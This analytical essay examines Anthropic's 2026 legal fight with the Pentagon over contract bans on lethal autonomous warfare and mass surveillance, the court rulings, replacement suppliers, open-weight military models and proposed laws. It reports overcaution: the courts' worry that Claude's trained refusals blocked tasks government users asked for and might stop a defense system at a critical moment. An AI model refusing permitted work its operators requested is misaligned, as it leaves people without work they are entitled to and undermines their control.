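Anthropic's refusal to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans did not stop the US military from using AI, and the military continued to use Claude for months. It is harder to say whether the refusal prevented the banned uses. In February the Pentagon denied using AI for autonomous weapons. If that is true, there was no such use to stop, and the dispute over weapons was about who would decide on later uses.

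### The ultimatum and the designations

The dispute ended a close relationship between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. The table lists the main events of 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Defense Secretary Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses |
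| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| February 27 | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; OpenAI makes its own deal with the Pentagon |
| March 3 | Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws |
| March 26 | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocks the government's measures in her case |
| April 8 | The federal appeals court in Washington declines to pause the other designation |
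| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic under one law |
| September 25 | The appeals court rules 2-1 for the Pentagon under the other |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the appeals court to rehear the case |
| November 18 | The government opposes a rehearing |

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, according to an undisputed account cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. He said that if Anthropic missed the deadline, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which excludes a supplier from defense systems on security grounds. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the bans. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they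 treat Claude as both a security risk and essential to the military.

The February 27 announcements did much more than end a contract. Trump's order covered every federal agency, including those with no role in defense, although he gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase out Claude. Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no law allowed him to order this.

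Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the designations on March 3. The next day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, "I think we are very close here." But the government told Lin's court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If officials believed that, a new contract would not have solved the problem. The talks would make more sense if the Pentagon thought the danger lay in the contract terms.

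### Can a supplier's limits be a security risk?

The two courts reached different results largely because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers acts by "any person" and includes the broader phrase "otherwise manipulate".

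Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read the law as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. In her view, a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on a contract term.

She also found the Pentagon's case poorly supported. Its only rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from the official negotiating the contract. Nothing in the record showed that the Pentagon had considered a milder measure, such as removing Claude through ordinary purchasing rules.

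Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it publicly. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without criticizing it publicly. Lin replied that the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had cleared and praised the company. Officials raised a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public.

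A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, considered this a deliberate manipulation of how the product works. The risk that Anthropic would manipulate Claude was therefore a "certainty", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Katsas did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that its motives don't matter under FASCSA.

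Katsas then considered whether the danger was serious enough. Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad, which Anthropic's filings identified as the capture of Venezuela's president. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to the opinion, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

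That was enough because the court asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court also resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was at stake. The majority accepted that a "clean break" was better than a slow review of every system that used Claude. It also found that Anthropic had lost the business over a contract term, not over its public statements.

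The practical worry behind the ruling is sound, because people may die if a missile defense system's model refuses a request at the wrong moment, whatever the developer's motives. The evidence that Claude would do this is weaker. The best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version, and the two disputed bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could train a future model to enforce them, but the Pentagon tests each new model before approving it and would probably notice, unless the refusals were rare.

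The majority's reading also applies to many companies besides Anthropic. Nearly all major developers, including OpenAI, train their models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that even an ordinary software company could count as a risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay. A defense secretary still has to find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But if courts defer to the secretary on both points, a supplier can't be confident that it won't be excluded for setting a lawful, openly stated limit.

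Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented for much the same reason. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only similarly hostile or deceptive acts because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Her interpretation fits the list of verbs better. The majority's best textual argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in this law and "adversary" in the other.

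The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The appeals court accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but held that FASCSA doesn't require one. The judges did disagree about retaliation, but Lin's case included the president's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, while the appeals case concerned only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. As a result, the exclusion is in force and the wider measures remain blocked, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

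Neither court said that the Pentagon must accept a developer's limits. That question is not at issue in the lawsuits, which are about how severely the government may treat a company that refuses. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic has asked either the same three judges or the full appeals court to reconsider. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also says that the Pentagon skipped the notice FASCSA requires, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier due process decisions, and that the judges ignored clear evidence of retaliation.

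The government replied that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). This claim is hard to accept because lawyers for other contractors are already warning their clients about the ruling.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample. The court had not announced a decision by early December. If Anthropic wins, defense contractors could use Claude again, but the Pentagon could still decline to buy it.

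### What happened to Claude?

The military used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report reposted by Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Trump's phase-out period allowed this. US forces therefore began the war with a model their own leaders had called a security risk, presumably still under the contract restrictions those leaders had called unacceptable. Those restrictions evidently didn't make Claude useless. The Pentagon could answer that it had no time to replace a working system in the first days of a war.

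The war also helped the Pentagon in court. In April, the appeals judges refused to pause the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a conflict. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reported that contractors could no longer use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and that civilian agencies could keep it. But National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, a commentary published that month, said the administration was reportedly complying with Lin's order and letting government employees and contractors keep using Claude. Practice may have varied between offices.

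On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed from all the department's systems within 180 days, by the start of September. In October the Pentagon was reported to have stopped using it. In November, when CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he ruled out only some uses: "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities".

Cybersecurity may be one of these. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, news reports cited by Lin said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense, had begun deploying Mythos. Mythos is a newer Anthropic model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, and in May Michael called it "a separate national security moment". Officials were apparently willing to deal with a supplier they distrusted when they badly wanted its product.

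By mid-October the Pentagon had not posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly, according to Steptoe, and was working through individual contracts and instructions instead. National Law Review asks whether a contractor must also give up an accounting tool that runs on Claude. Some companies may remove every Anthropic product to be safe.

The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude probably stopped far more military use of the model than Anthropic's bans did. Anthropic was willing to let the armed forces use Claude to analyze intelligence, plan operations and propose weapons for a person to approve, but it lost that work because it refused two other uses.

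### How easily could the Pentagon replace Claude?

A refusal prevents a use only if the customer can't find an adequate replacement. Replacements for Anthropic were available almost at once. xAI had already accepted all lawful uses, and OpenAI signed its agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Around May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven other companies, including Nvidia and SpaceX. By August, ChatGPT and Grok had joined Gemini on GenAI.mil.

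A single company's refusal is unlikely to stop military use if several others could supply a good enough model. Suppose seven companies could each supply one, and each has an 80% chance of refusing on principle. If they decide independently, the chance that all seven refuse is only about 21% (0.8^7), so the armed force has about a 79% chance of finding at least one willing supplier.

In practice, companies influence each other's decisions. Those that saw the government punish Anthropic for refusing may be more likely to agree, because they know they could be punished too. Refusals could also spread if employees at several companies demanded the same limits. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but both companies still supply the Pentagon.

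In an earlier case, Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 and Palantir took over. Google's withdrawal may have slowed the project for a while, but Maven became the main US targeting system. Google has since returned to defense work.

Signing a contract with a new supplier takes less time than replacing the old supplier's model. Someone has to approve the new model for classified networks, connect it to the same data, and check that prompts written for Claude still produce sound answers. The six-month phase-out suggests roughly how long officials expected this to take. The military could keep using Claude during those months, so it did not have to go without a model. Anthropic could not switch Claude off. If it had been able to, its refusal would have caused a longer interruption.

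Replacing a model could also leave a force with a worse tool. No public study compares military planning before and after the switch, so it isn't known whether the Pentagon's planning got worse. The companies' newest models are close enough in ability that a large, lasting decline seems unlikely.

### Models that need no one's permission

A developer's refusal has even less effect with open-weight models, because an armed force can run them without the developer's consent. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers in China, some of them at the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research institute, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama. It was meant to process intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta prohibited military use in its terms and said the Chinese army had no authorization, but it had no way to take the model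 back.

ChatBIT was a research project, and Reuters did not show that any unit had used it in operations. But Meta's ban on military use had failed to stop researchers in China from using Llama. Days after the report, Meta lifted the ban for US defense agencies and their contractors, and Scale AI offered them a version of Llama adapted for military work.

Chinese institutions now have strong models of their own. In October 2025, Reuters reported that the state arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek, an open-weight Chinese model. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, but that figure doesn't show whether the assessments were right. A team based mostly at Zhengzhou University also used a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to run the simulated enemy defenses for its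 IFPV planning system.

This shows that military researchers can build planning tools without asking a company such as Anthropic, though it doesn't prove that Chinese forces send open-weight agents into combat. The same is true in the United States, where Nvidia, one of the Pentagon's suppliers, publishes open-weight models. A military that runs such a model needs its own computers and engineers. The model may be weaker than the best closed ones but still good enough for a narrow task, such as turning an order into instructions for a few drones.

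### What can a refusal still achieve?

Because of Anthropic's refusal, Pentagon staff had to spend time and effort finding every system that used Claude and replacing it. A force that expects a supplier to refuse may also keep a second model ready, which reduces the disruption but costs money. An early legal analysis in Lawfare took seriously the Pentagon's concern about relying on a supplier that might refuse, though it found the designation legally weak.

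Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The appeals court doubted that the label had hurt the company much, noting that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. In November, its stock market debut raised a record $81.3 billion. Anthropic has enough civilian business to afford losing the Pentagon as a customer, but a startup that depends on defense contracts probably doesn't, so other firms may not be able to follow its example.

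The dispute may also have improved the terms others received. OpenAI's contract has more conditions than a plain any-lawful-use clause, and on March 2, while the dispute was in the news, OpenAI got firmer wording on domestic surveillance. The published terms on weapons changed less. Public pressure is a likely reason for the better terms, though the Pentagon might have agreed to them anyway. Michael's "very close" email suggests the Pentagon was still willing to bargain with Anthropic too.

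The refusal has drawn attention. Former defense secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and Catholic theologians have urged the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The dispute also made much more of the contract language public, so voters know more about what the Pentagon wants to be allowed to do. This attention can lead to legislation that restricts weapons, though it doesn't restrict any by itself.

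### Limits set by law

A law would keep one country's military from avoiding a developer's limits by switching to another model. If Congress barred the Pentagon from letting an agent attack people without human control, the ban would apply whichever company supplied the model and whether or not its weights were open. A statute would also be harder to change than a contract, and commanders would know the limit before an operation began.

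People on both sides of the dispute could support a new law from Congress. Thayer, whose institute filed the only brief for the government in the appeals case, argues that officials accountable to the public, not companies, should set the terms of war. That is a good reason for Congress to act, since its members are accountable too. Anthropic has complained that surveillance law has not kept up with AI, so it presumably wants new rules. The appeals court majority left it to the president and the secretary of war to weigh the risks of unreliable AI against those of overly restricted AI, but Congress could narrow their discretion by law.

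The Senate committee's version of the defense bill for fiscal 2027 would require that operators be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon. This is weaker than requiring approval of each strike, but fairly close to the position of Anthropic, which opposes lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. An agent that carried out a whole operation on one order could still be legal if an officer could watch and halt it. Using such an agent would be harder to justify where the enemy was likely to jam the officer's link to it.

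Such a law could also strengthen OpenAI's contract without an amendment, because the contract's ban on directing autonomous weapons depends on what law and policy require. If Congress required operators to be able to stop a weapon, OpenAI could argue that its ban covered any weapon operators could not stop. Contracts that allow all lawful uses would also cover fewer uses.

Enforcement would still be difficult because most of the relevant operations are secret. But Congress can demand records and question officers under oath, while a developer may not be able to see the prompts. The record-keeping rules in the Senate draft and the House committee's program for AI incidents would help show whether the limits were working. A separate Senate bill mentioned by The Vanguard USA, on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, might also help.

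The main argument against a strict law is that it wouldn't bind rivals. If Chinese forces used unsupervised agents, they could act faster than American commanders who had to follow the law. Congress could reduce that problem by exempting defenses against incoming missiles and drones, where seconds matter most and the target is usually a machine. The House and Senate still have to agree on the final bill. If they drop the Senate's provision, the main remaining limits on autonomous weapons will be a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite, the general law of war, and contracts that mostly refer to those two.
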